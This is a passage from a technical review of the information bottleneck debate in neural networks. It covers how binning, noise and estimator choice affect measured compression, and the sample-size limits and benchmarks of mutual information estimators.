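At w = 0.1, tanh is almost linear over the relevant range, and the outputs fall into a few bins around zero. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and the entropy is close to its maximum, log₂ 30. At w = 10, about 87% of inputs land in the two outermost bins. As the weight grows further, T is nearly determined by the sign of X, and its entropy approaches 1 bit.

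With ReLU, half of the inputs are negative, and their outputs always land in the bin that contains zero. The outputs for the other half spread over more bins as w grows. When w is large, each tenfold increase adds about 1.7 bits of mutual information, without limit.

The steady rise with ReLU is an effect of scale. A larger weight only stretches the ReLU outputs, so rescaling the bins to match removes the rise. The tanh column still falls at large weights after rescaling, because saturation changes the shape of the distribution as well as its width.

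Even with tanh, the fall in information depends on where the bin edges lie. Saxe and colleagues also tried bins evenly spaced in wX, the neuron's input before tanh is applied. This packs the edges tightly near −1 and 1, where the saturated outputs are. With these bins, the information in the one-neuron model kept rising with the weight. Compression also disappeared from most layers of the full tanh network, although the network and its training had not changed.

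They also tried bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision. Most layers kept 12 bits of information throughout training. Only the last and smallest tanh layers lost information, near the end of training, when their saturated outputs were rounded.

The one-neuron model explains compression during training only if the weights grow. Saxe and colleagues argue that this growth is almost unavoidable in tanh networks, because a tanh network with small weights computes an almost linear function of its input and needs larger weights to solve a nonlinear task. In their experiments the weights did grow, and the activations of the last three tanh layers ended up in the outermost bins. Saturation is another possible explanation for the slow second phase of the 2017 experiment. A saturated neuron passes back only a very small gradient, so learning slows at about the time the binned information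 falls.

### The reply, and bins that adapt

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied to the criticism in the later version of their 2017 paper, which Shwartz-Ziv reprints in his thesis. They object mainly to the fixed bins and noise. Activations in a ReLU network vary greatly in size, so using a single range for all of training makes the estimate for one layer at one epoch depend on unrelated layers and epochs.

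The objection draws on *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found that the largest activations in a ReLU network could differ by a factor of up to 100 between layers and epochs. If the bins are wide enough to cover the largest activations, nearly all of another layer's activations may fall into the lowest bin.

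Chelombiev and colleagues developed two estimators that adapt to each layer at each epoch. One places the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of distinct activation values. The other is a kernel density estimator whose noise variance grows in proportion to the layer's largest activation. (This corrects for scale only in part. Doubling every activation doubles the variance, but the typical size of the noise grows by a factor of only about 1.4.)

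Equal-count bins measure something different from fixed bins. In the one-neuron model, they would give a tanh neuron log₂ 30 bits at every weight, because tanh preserves the order of its inputs and each bin would keep its share of them. The value would fall only once the neuron saturated so much that different outputs were stored as the same number. In a layer of several neurons, it can also fall if the neurons' activations form fewer distinct patterns.

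Chelombiev and colleagues trained networks on the 2017 problem with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, using 50 sets of starting weights for each activation function. In one ReLU network, the kernel estimator with fixed noise showed no compression in the hidden layers, but the adaptive version showed it in two of them. Other ReLU networks behaved quite differently, although only their random starting weights differed. I(X;T) only rose in some, hardly moved in others, and in others fell first and rose later, the reverse of the order the theory predicts. These rises and falls mostly cancelled out in the average over all 50 networks.

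Tanh still gave the strongest compression, but mutual information also fell on average with ELU, Swish and centred softplus, which don't flatten at both ends. Ordinary softplus gave a different amount of compression from the centred version, although the two functions differ only by a constant. Adding a constant to the outputs doesn't change an estimate made with equal-count bins, so the networks must have trained differently. An activation function can therefore affect compression through the weights a network learns, as well as through the shape of its output.

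These results show that measured compression doesn't require saturation at both ends, and that measurements with fixed bins can't establish that ReLU networks never compress. They don't show that adaptive bins recover the true information, which is infinite or constant in these networks. The objection to fixed bins doesn't undermine the tanh result, because tanh outputs have a fixed range and moving the bin edges was enough to remove most of the compression.

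### Other estimators

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also cite several studies that found compression with other estimators. In one, Noshad and Hero (2018) introduced the ensemble dependency graph estimator (EDGE). It uses a hash function that tends to give nearby points the same code, then counts how often each input code occurs with each layer code. It also combines several estimates to reduce bias. According to Shwartz-Ziv, Noshad and Hero found a fitting phase and a compression phase on MNIST, in both fully connected and convolutional networks.

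EDGE is designed to handle more dimensions than a table of bins can, which helps with large layers. But its hash codes, like bins, group nearby activations together, so in a deterministic network a fall in mutual information measured with EDGE may be only geometric compression.

Shwartz-Ziv also reports that Nash and colleagues (2018) saw compression in a convolutional ReLU network on MNIST. They trained a second network to generate the input from a layer's activations, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information. This bound can fall because the input becomes harder for the second network to reconstruct, even if the activations still contain all the information.

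Saxe and colleagues stress that better estimation cannot settle the dispute by itself, because the result still depends on the assumed noise or bins. One way to separate estimation error from the choice of noise is to study models in which the information can be calculated once the noise is specified. Gabrié and colleagues (2018) used methods from statistical mechanics to calculate mutual information in deep networks, and Shwartz-Ziv calls the results promising in various special cases. Saxe and colleagues used a simpler model, the linear network.

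### Linear networks and generalisation

A linear network has no activation functions, so each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Saxe and colleagues generated the training data with a "teacher", a fixed linear rule with random weights and some noise added to its output. They then trained a "student" network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and a single output to reproduce the teacher's output. Because they knew the teacher's rule, they could calculate the student's error on new data exactly.

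The inputs are Gaussian, and so are the hidden activations. Saxe and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise of variance 1 on each hidden neuron, for the purpose of measurement only. The mutual information then follows from a formula. If W̄ is the product of all the weight matrices up to the hidden layer, the information in bits is

I(X;T) = ½ log₂ det( W̄W̄ᵀ + I )

where I on the right is the identity matrix and det is the determinant, which here grows with the weights. For a single neuron with an input of variance 1, this reduces to ½ log₂(1 + w²).

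The linear student generalised well without compressing. A student trained on as many examples as it had inputs overfitted badly, and it did not compress either. The path of I(X;T) was similar in both cases, so it could not have been used to predict which student would do well on new data. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns in the 2017 problem compressed substantially but still overfitted modestly.

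These experiments show that a network can generalise without compressing, in the measured sense, but they are weaker evidence on whether compression helps. In the linear task, every direction of the input had the same variance and the teacher network's weights were all drawn from the same distribution, so no part of the input was an obvious one to discard. Saxe and colleagues point out that in real tasks the high-variance directions may also be the relevant ones, but they did not investigate this case.

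The measured mutual information cannot determine generalisation by itself, because networks that make identical predictions can have different values. For example, a linear network with one hidden neuron, a first weight of 3 and a second weight of 1 outputs 3X. Swapping the two weights leaves the output unchanged for every input. But with noise of variance 1 on the hidden neuron, the neuron has about 1.7 bits of information about X in the first network and 0.5 bits in the second.

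In their reply, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call the linear network a toy example. They point instead to a correlation in Chelombiev's experiments and to the bound on generalisation error that they had proposed with Painsky, which doesn't apply to binned estimates.

Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression correlated with accuracy only in the output layer. They gave each network a compression score, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the final I(X;T) to its highest value in training, averaged over layers. A layer that peaked at 10 bits and ended at 8 would score 0.2. Compression in the hidden layers had no significant correlation with accuracy among ReLU networks with different starting weights, and the averages for different activation functions showed none either. The output layer produces the class probabilities, and an accurate, confident classifier pushes these towards 0 and 1, so compression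 there may result from good performance rather than cause it. Chelombiev and colleagues describe the score as ad hoc and note that they tested only very small networks.

### Training without gradient noise

To test whether noise in stochastic gradient descent causes compression, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with two methods. One computed each update from a single randomly chosen example, and the other used the exact gradient over the whole training set. The tanh networks compressed strongly under both methods, and the information paths of the ReLU networks also differed little between the two.

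Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument, which says that random fluctuations spread the weights as widely as a low training error permits. That spread is variation between training runs, whereas H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input in a single network with fixed weights. A typical set of weights drawn from the widest distribution need not maximize that uncertainty.

The change from drift to diffusion occurred in every network they examined, including ReLU and linear networks that did not compress. They explain it with a linear network that has one hidden neuron. The weights start out too small, so nearly all the training examples push them in the same direction and the average gradient is large. Near the minimum of the error, the average gradient approaches zero, but the gradients of individual examples still differ. The fluctuations therefore become larger than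 the average gradient, even though the first weight has grown, and with fixed noise a larger weight increases the measured information.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's evidence for the mechanism was that this change coincided with the start of compression. Both could follow from the network having fitted the data, since by then the average gradient is small and the weights are large enough to saturate tanh. Their reply doesn't discuss the exact-gradient runs, and the paper still concludes that diffusion produces the compression. For networks of this kind, those runs are strong evidence against that conclusion.

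### Weight penalties and irrelevant inputs

L2 regularisation, also called weight decay, adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. When Chelombiev and colleagues applied it to the hidden layers of their ReLU networks, the average I(X;T) fell clearly in the later stages of training. Even the smallest penalty they tried had a visible effect. Larger penalties moved the layers towards a single point on the information plane and increased compression most in the layers nearest the input. Test accuracy kept rising, without the overfitting usually seen late in training.

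A weight penalty tends to shrink activations. Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect equal-count bins, so a fall in mutual information measured with them would mean that the pattern of activations had changed as well. Shwartz-Ziv reports that Elad and colleagues (2018) used a different estimator, a separately trained neural network, to estimate mutual information on MNIST. Their ReLU networks did not compress under ordinary cross-entropy training, but did when they added weight decay. This supports the role of the penalty, and the activation function cannot explain the difference because it was the same in both cases.

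Whether regularisation causes compression depends on the form of the penalty and on the network. The penalty that Goldfeld and colleagues used on their noisy tanh network nearly eliminated compression.

The task also matters. Saxe and colleagues found no compression in linear networks on a task where every input direction was equally informative, but Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in a linear network trained to classify. The two studies also added noise in different places, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

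To test the effect of irrelevant inputs, Saxe and colleagues gave the linear teacher 100 inputs but set its weights on 70 of them to zero, so only the other 30 affected the answer. The student's total information about its input rose, with no compression phase. But its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first rose and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones increased strongly. The student discarded irrelevant information while it learned the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

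This result supports the intuition behind the bottleneck theory more than it supports the two-phase claim. It also shows a limitation of the information plane, whose horizontal axis, I(X;T), combines relevant and irrelevant information. When the gain in relevant information exceeds the loss of irrelevant information, I(X;T) rises even though the network is learning to ignore most of its input. To detect the loss, an experimenter has to know which parts of the input are irrelevant and measure the information about them separately.

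## How accurately can mutual information be estimated from samples?

With about 10,000 samples, current estimators can measure a few bits of mutual information between low-dimensional variables quite accurately. They can measure tens of bits, or the information between vectors of hundreds of numbers, only when the dependence has a simple structure that the method can exploit. Choosing a bin width or a noise level makes I(X;T) finite, but the experimenter still has to estimate it from a limited number of pairs (x, t).

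### Counting, kernels and neighbours

The plug-in estimator counts how often each value and each pair of values occurs, and uses these frequencies in place of the probabilities in the definition of mutual information. The binned estimates in the 2017 experiment are plug-in estimates. Estimators that use adaptive bins or EDGE's hash codes group the values differently but still count them.

The frequencies are right on average, but mutual information is a nonlinear function of them. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, point out that this makes the estimate biased, and that the bias usually matters more than random scatter. For example, suppose two independent fair coins are each tossed twice. With probability 1/4, both coins change sides on the second toss, so they look perfectly linked and the estimate is 1 bit.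 Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average estimate is a quarter of a bit, although the true value is zero.

The estimate can also be far too low. Suppose the input determines 20 binary neurons, which are independent of one another and equally likely to be on or off. The layer has about a million equally likely patterns, so I(X;T) is 20 bits. In 10,000 samples, nearly every pattern that appears does so only once. The plug-in estimate is therefore close to log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, which is the highest value that 10,000 samples can give. With ten such neurons there are only 1,024 patterns, and the same number of samples gives an estimate within about 0.1 bits of the true value.

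Estimating mutual information between continuous variables takes more samples with every added dimension. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that if each coordinate has a range A and the joint density varies over distances as short as a, an accurate estimate takes many more than (A/a)ᴷ samples, where K is the total number of coordinates in the two variables. If A/a and K are both 10, (A/a)ᴷ is ten billion. They put the practical limit of traditional methods at about K = 10.

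The bumps in a kernel density estimator are usually Gaussian. If the layer has Gaussian noise of width σ and its n inputs are equally likely, T is a mixture of n Gaussians. No simple formula gives the entropy of such a mixture, but Artemy Kolchinsky and Brendan Tracey published bounds in 2017 that need only the distances dᵢⱼ between the noiseless activations for inputs i and j:

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln[ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/8σ²) ] ≤ I(X;T) ≤ −(1/n) Σᵢ ln[ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σ²) ]

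Natural logarithms give the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For two inputs whose activations are 2σ apart, the bounds are 0.32 and 0.82 bits, and the true value is about 0.49. At a distance of 6σ, the bounds are 0.98 and 1.00 bits. The bounds are tight when the activations are well separated or nearly identical, and loose in between. Both bounds treat the n inputs as the whole distribution, so neither can exceed log n.

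The most widely used nearest-neighbour method is the KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in 2004. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y. It then counts how many samples lie closer than that in x alone (nₓ) and in y alone (n_y). The estimate is

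I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) ]

where N is the number of samples and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y depend strongly on each other, samples that are close in x are also close in y, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. If they are independent, many samples are close in one variable and far apart in the other.

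KSG uses small neighbourhoods where data are dense and large ones where they are sparse, so it doesn't require a bin width. It assumes that the density is nearly constant within each neighbourhood. This assumption fails when the dependence is so strong that the data lie along a thin sheet. Because nₓ and n_y are at least k − 1, the estimate also cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is about 12 bits for 10,000 samples and k = 3. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true mutual information.

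### Learned critics

Neural estimators avoid densities altogether. They train a network called a critic, f(x,y), to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs whose x and y come from different samples. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) maximises the right-hand side of

I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[ f(x,y) ] − ln E_mixed[ exp f(x,y) ]

The first average is over real pairs and the second over mixed ones. The two sides are equal when f is the logarithm of p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)), up to a constant.

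The inequality holds for exact averages, but MINE uses sample averages. The second is an average of exponentials, and a few very rare pairs may contribute most of its total. The estimate is too high if those pairs are missing from the sample, and it drops abruptly if one turns up. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore describe MINE as highly variable and not strictly a lower bound in practice. A variant called SMILE limits how large the critic's scores can be, which reduces the variation but leads to overestimates when the mutual information is high.

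InfoNCE turns the problem into a matching game. It takes a batch of K real pairs and trains the critic to pick out, for each x, its own y from among the K in the batch:

I(X;Y) ≥ ln K + E[ (1/K) Σᵢ ln( exp f(xᵢ,yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right partner. Its logarithm is at most zero, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K. A batch of 128 limits the estimate to 7 bits, and a 20-bit estimate would need a batch of more than a million. InfoNCE estimates vary much less than MINE estimates, and on new pairs their average is a lower bound on the mutual information.

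Both methods can overfit. With a fixed dataset, a large critic can memorise which y came with which x. It then picks the correct y for every x in its training pairs, and InfoNCE returns ln K even if X and Y are independent. Testing the critic on held-out pairs removes this error, but the estimate will be too low if the critic has memorised the pairs instead of learning the dependence. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that developers often test estimators with a new batch of data at every training step. Overfitting cannot occur in such tests, so their results are weak evidence of how a method will perform on a fixed dataset.

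Critics can also miss much of the dependence. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, give the example of matching successive video frames. If a scene contains many objects, tracking a few of them is enough to tell the right next frame from random ones, so training does little to make the critic use the rest.

### Entropy differences, upper bounds and matrix-based entropy

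*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proposed a difference-of-entropies estimator. It fits one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, because an imperfect model predicts worse than the true distribution. The difference between the two losses is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. If H(X) is known exactly, only the second model is needed, and its errors can only lower the estimate, which gives the Barber-Agakov lower bound.

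An upper bound is available when the layer is random and the distribution p(t|x) of its activations for each input is known. For any fixed reference distribution r(t),

I(X;T) ≤ E_x D[ p(t|x) ‖ r(t) ]

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The excess is D[p(t)‖r(t)], so the bound is tight when r resembles the overall distribution of activations. For a deterministic layer with continuous activations it is infinite.

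Matrix-based Rényi entropy replaces probabilities with a table of similarities. For n samples, it computes a similarity between every pair, typically exp(−d²/2σ²), and divides the resulting matrix by n so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1. The entropy of order α is then

S_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ λᵢ^α

with α usually set just above 1. If all samples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If all are far apart, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the entropy is log₂ n. For a pair of variables, the method multiplies their two similarity matrices entry by entry and rescales the product to get a joint entropy, which it subtracts from the sum of the separate entropies.

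Matrix-based entropy needs no density estimate, so it can handle wide layers. But the result depends on the kernel width σ, much as a binned estimate depends on the bin width. As α approaches 1, two samples at distance 1 have an entropy of about 0.72 bits with σ = 1 and about 1 bit with σ = 0.25. Stretching a layer also changes the result, although it leaves mutual information unchanged. Matrix-based entropy is therefore a separate measure of how spread out the samples are, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on Shannon entropy.

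| Estimator | Relation to the true information | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in counts | neither bound | log₂ N |
| Pairwise kernel formulas | one lower and one upper bound, for the given inputs and noise | log₂ N |
| KSG | neither bound | close to log₂ N |
| MINE | lower bound only with exact averages | no fixed limit |
| InfoNCE | lower bound on average, on new pairs | log₂ K (batch size K) |
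| Difference of entropies | neither bound | no fixed limit |
| Divergence from a reference distribution | upper bound if p(t\|x) is known | no fixed limit |
| Matrix-based Rényi entropy | different quantity | log₂ N |

### The limit set by the sample size

A general result partly explains the ceilings in the table. McAllester and Stratos proved that a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound on mutual information cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size. Such a bound is at or below the true information with, say, 99% probability, whatever the distribution.

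Their argument is easiest to follow for MINE's formula. Suppose the critic's scores run from 0 to F, and the sample is as favourable as possible, with every real pair scoring F and every mixed pair scoring 0. The formula then gives F. But a kind of mixed pair that occurs on average once in N draws will be absent from a sample of N with probability at least 1/4. If those unseen pairs also score F, the true average of the exponentiated scores over mixed pairs is at least exp(F)/N, and using it in the formula gives at most F − ln(exp(F)/N) = ln N. An estimate guaranteed with high confidence has to allow for this possibility, so it can never exceed ln N.

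The general proof applies the same idea to the divergence D(p‖q) between any two distributions. It mixes a little of p into q to form a new distribution q′, which draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Since q′ is everywhere at least p/N, D(p‖q′) is at most ln N, however large D(p‖q) is. But N draws from q′ have at least a 1/4 chance of including none from p, and they are then indistinguishable from draws from q. A method that is safe for q′ must therefore also report at most ln N for q, even if p is known exactly.

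For 10,000 samples, ln N is about 13.3 bits, well below the 20 bits in the binary neuron example. A method may still be able to support a claim of 20 bits from 10,000 samples by exploiting the fact that, for mutual information, q consists of the marginals of p. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats on lower bounds on mutual information computed from samples alone, which is about 33.8 bits for 10,000 samples. Their proof relies on repeated values. If a distribution has a vast number of rare values, a sample will almost never contain any of them twice, so it can't be used to tell that distribution from one with only about N² values, whose entropy is about 2 ln N.

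The example of the 20 neurons shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Ten thousand samples form about 50 million pairs, and two samples have the same pattern with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so about 48 pairs should match. The negative logarithm of the matching probability never exceeds the entropy, so counting matches supports a lower bound of nearly 20 bits from data for which the plug-in estimate is 13.3. Ozair and colleagues prove the log N limit for divergences in general and also state it for mutual information, but this example shows that the second step doesn't hold. At 40 bits, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain no matches, and no distribution-free method could confirm the value.

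Assumptions can raise these limits. An experimenter who knows that the 20 neurons are independent can measure each neuron's entropy separately and add the results. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on normal variables with 128 coordinates each, using a new batch of 128 samples at each of 3,000 training steps. The table gives the results in bits.

| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
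|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE stopped at its ceiling of 7 bits. MINE exceeded ln N, which the theorem allows because MINE's output has no guarantee, but it was unstable and still much too low. The difference of entropies was nearly right in every row. The models fitted for this column were Gaussian, like the data, but logistic models did about as well even though their shape didn't match the data. The test made every method look more accurate than it would normally be, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one's settings to get its final estimate as close as possible to the known answer.

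The limits mainly affect I(X;T), the horizontal axis of the information plane. I(T;Y) cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally common digits. But I(X;T) could be hundreds of bits for a wide layer that processes photographs, so an estimate of it depends almost entirely on the method's assumptions.

### Tests with known answers

Testing an estimator requires data whose mutual information is known, and for a long time that mostly meant data from normal distributions. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) created more varied test data. They started with normal and Student distributions, whose mutual information can be calculated from formulas, and applied invertible transformations to the variables, which leave mutual information unchanged. They then compared nine estimators on 40 of these tasks, using 10,000 samples.

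A histogram estimator was unusable when X and Y had four or more coordinates in total. KSG was accurate on normal distributions in which every coordinate was related to every other. When only two coordinates of X were related to two of Y and the rest were noise, it returned about 70% of the true value with five coordinates on each side and about 10% with 25, because the irrelevant coordinates determined which samples counted as neighbours. Neural estimators found the relevant pairs and remained stable. Heavy-tailed Student distributions were difficult for every method, even after a transformation that shortened the tails.

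The warped tasks also showed that estimates can change when the true value doesn't. One transformation twists the data into a spiral by rotating each point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. When each variable had three coordinates, neural estimators were accurate up to about 7.2 bits on normally distributed data but only up to about 2.9 bits after the twist. Training can reshape a layer's activations just as drastically, so a falling estimate may mean only that the dependence has become harder for the estimator to find.

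Mutual information can be harder to estimate on normal data than on other kinds of data, however. When *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (the 2024 benchmark suite) spread the information over 16 independent sources, all the estimators became inaccurate on normal data, but some remained accurate on images and sentence embeddings.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, and found "no universal winner". Nearest-neighbour methods did best in low dimensions and needed the least computation. MINE and InfoNCE gave usable results from as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but their estimates could not reach high values. MINDE, which derives mutual information from diffusion models (networks trained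 to remove noise from data), did best with high dimensions and high mutual information, but it needed many samples and tended to overestimate when it had few.

MINDE's accuracy depended on the distribution of each variable as well as on the dependence between them. When each variable had 64 coordinates and the true mutual information was about 185 bits, MINDE estimated about 144 bits from normally distributed data. Foresti and colleagues then transformed each coordinate to make it uniformly distributed, which left the true value unchanged, but MINDE's estimate fell to about 72 bits.

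The estimates from every estimator tested eventually levelled off as the true mutual information rose, even for two normal variables, whose mutual information depends only on their correlation. One reason is limited numerical precision. When the correlation is a millionth below 1, the mutual information is about 9.5 bits, and single-precision arithmetic can hardly represent correlations any closer to 1. Beyond that point, a tiny error in the correlation causes a large error in the mutual information.

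Foresti and colleagues also built tests from real images. They either paired images of the same class, so that the two shared only the class label, or set the brightness of two images to linked values. On raw MNIST images with linked brightness and a true value of 7.2 bits, MINE was wrong by 3.3 bits and MINDE by 1.3. On raw CIFAR-10 photographs, the critic-based methods failed completely. When a trained network first compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, the same methods and KSG were accurate to within about 0.05 bits. The images in that test shared only the class label, at most 3.3 bits, which a network trained to classify would preserve, so the result does not show that compression would preserve everything a layer holds about its input.

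### Recent estimators

*Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025) separates the dependence between two variables from each variable's own distribution. A copula is the joint distribution of variables after each has been transformed to be uniform, and a vector copula extends this to whole vectors. The mutual information between X and Y depends only on their vector copula. The estimator trains two networks, one to turn X into standard normal noise and one to do the same for Y, then converts the results to ranks and fits a mixture of simple Gaussian copulas to them. It chooses the number of components, from 1 to 32, by checking the fit on held-out data. If both networks transform their variables perfectly, any error in the fitted copula makes the estimate too low.

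Chen and colleagues tested the method with 10,000 samples and 2 to 64 dimensions. It was consistently among the best, including on the spiral and on heavy-tailed data. It also did well on one of two sets of artificial images, with each image compressed to 16 numbers. When the true value was 7, it estimated 6.53 on blurred spots, compared with 5.46 for MINE and 3.83 for InfoNCE. On rectangles, it estimated 5.02 and MINE estimated 5.39. It had no clear advantage on language-model embeddings with little shared information. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, and Foresti and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

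In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) address small samples. They trained a network on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information to take in a whole dataset and output an estimate directly. For datasets of 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions, the network needed about half as many samples as the next best method to give reliable estimates. A second version outputs intervals, which were well calibrated. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and its accuracy depends on how closely new data resemble the distributions used in training. It includes a check that flags data very far from those distributions.

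Abdelaleem and colleagues instead ask when a critic can be trusted with a small dataset. They conclude that the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the shared structure, not on the number of recorded variables. They report reliable estimates for vectors of 500 numbers from as few as 256 samples, provided a few hidden variables account for the dependence. Their procedure stops training early, repeats the estimate on parts of the data, and either attaches a confidence interval or flags the result as unreliable. A network layer may well have this kind of low-dimensional structure, but each layer has to be checked.

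### Self-consistency tests

The true mutual information for a layer of a real network is unknown, but it must satisfy some relationships, so experimenters can check whether an estimator's results satisfy them.

One way to check an estimator is to shuffle the pairs, matching each x with a randomly chosen y. The two variables keep their own distributions but become independent, so the estimate should be close to zero. McAllester and Stratos did this with the difference of entropies. Their estimate fell from 120 bits to −2.4 bits for pairs of related news articles, and from 55 bits to −2.6 bits for pairs of translated sentences. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative values give an idea of the size of the error near zero.

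The data-processing inequality provides another check. Foresti and colleagues describe a version in which the experimenter corrupts a variable in stages, for example by covering more and more of an image. The information about the original must never rise from one stage to the next. A related test uses additivity, because two independent copies of a pair of variables should have twice the mutual information of a single copy.

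An estimator that always returns zero is useless, but it passes the shuffling, data-processing and additivity tests. In the test on compressed photographs by Foresti and colleagues, a weighted nearest-neighbour method had an error equal to the true value at every level, as it would if it always returned zero. An experimenter should therefore also test the estimator on data that have a known, positive mutual information and resemble the real data in dimension, sample size and amount of information.

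Repeating the estimate on a fraction of the data can reveal whether it has hit a ceiling set by the sample size. For the 20 binary neurons, the plug-in estimate is about 13.3 bits with 10,000 samples and 12.3 bits with 5,000. An estimate that drops by one bit each time the sample is halved reflects the sample size, not the layer. InfoNCE estimates need the same check, with the batch size reduced instead.

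### Usable information

Some questions about a representation concern what another system could extract from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a separate quantity for this purpose. It starts from a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Each decoder f takes a representation t and assigns a probability f(y|t) to every possible y. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best decoder in the family:

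H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(y|t) ]

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in loss that access to T makes possible:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

where H_V(Y) is the loss of the best decoder that ignores T. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family it can be much less.

Suppose T consists of two independent fair bits, a and b, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. T determines Y, so I(T;Y) is 1 bit. But no linear classifier can predict Y better than guessing, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. If the next layer adds a neuron that computes the product ab, the usable information rises to 1 bit, because a + b − 2ab equals Y. Processing can therefore increase usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Usable information is also asymmetric,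 because decoding Y from T may be easier than decoding T from Y.

Usable information can be finite where mutual information is infinite. If the decoders predict a continuous input with a linear function of T and a Gaussian error of fixed width, usable information is proportional to the variance that the best linear prediction explains.

In practice, an experimenter trains a probe from the family and measures its loss on held-out data. The estimate will be too low if training misses the best decoder. It also depends on the choice of family, so the result means little unless the family is stated. Sample size is much less of an obstacle. McAllester and Stratos show that the error in measuring a fixed model's average loss shrinks as 1/√N if the loss per example is bounded. With a bound of 10 bits per example and 10,000 held-out examples, the measured loss is within about 0.14 bits of the true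 average with 95% confidence.

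## Do small networks compress when the information can be computed, and does compression go with generalisation?

Small networks often compress when I(X;T) is finite and computable. Some don't, and in others most of the fall in I(X;T) comes at the start of training, earlier than the theory predicts. Compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Retaining less about the input goes with higher accuracy in some groups of networks and lower accuracy in others. At least one kind of network classifies photographs well while retaining everything about the input until the final step of its computation.

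Researchers get a finite I(X;T) without choosing bins afterwards by changing the network so that it rounds its activations, multiplies them by random noise, or reduces each one to a single bit.

### Networks that round their own activations

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks with 8-bit activations. After each layer, they rounded every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values between the layer's smallest and largest activations, and passed only the rounded values to the next layer. They ignored the rounding when calculating gradients.

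They used the 12-bit problem from the 2017 experiment and ran all 4,096 patterns through each network, so they could calculate I(X;T) exactly. They trained tanh and ReLU versions for 8,000 epochs and averaged 50 runs of each. In the tanh networks, only the last hidden layer compressed, and I(X;T) stayed almost constant in the earlier ones. In the ReLU networks, no hidden layer compressed, and the last one gained a little information after about epoch 1,800. The output layer compressed in both.

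The contrast Saxe and colleagues reported between tanh and ReLU therefore remains without estimation error. But when Lorenzen and colleagues measured ordinary tanh networks with the original 30 bins, they saw both phases in every layer. Most of that compression disappeared when they computed the mutual information exactly.

The result also depends on the precision of the activations. With 4-bit activations, more layers lost information and the information planes looked like those estimated by binning, but the networks fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse bins ignore details a network needs. With 32-bit activations, the networks lost almost no information between layers.

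On MNIST, a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons compressed slightly at around epoch 1,500 and reached an accuracy of about 90%. A network with four layers of ten neurons and a small convolutional network both reached about 95% or more, and their hidden layers lost almost no information. The more accurate networks thus compressed less, though they also had more capacity.

In another test on the 12-bit problem, they first trained networks on randomly shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs. I(X;T) and information about the true labels both rose in the hidden layers, but accuracy did not improve. A layer that distinguishes more inputs can carry more information about any set of labels, including labels the network was not trained on. A rise in a hidden layer's I(T;Y) is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the task.

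### Dropout noise

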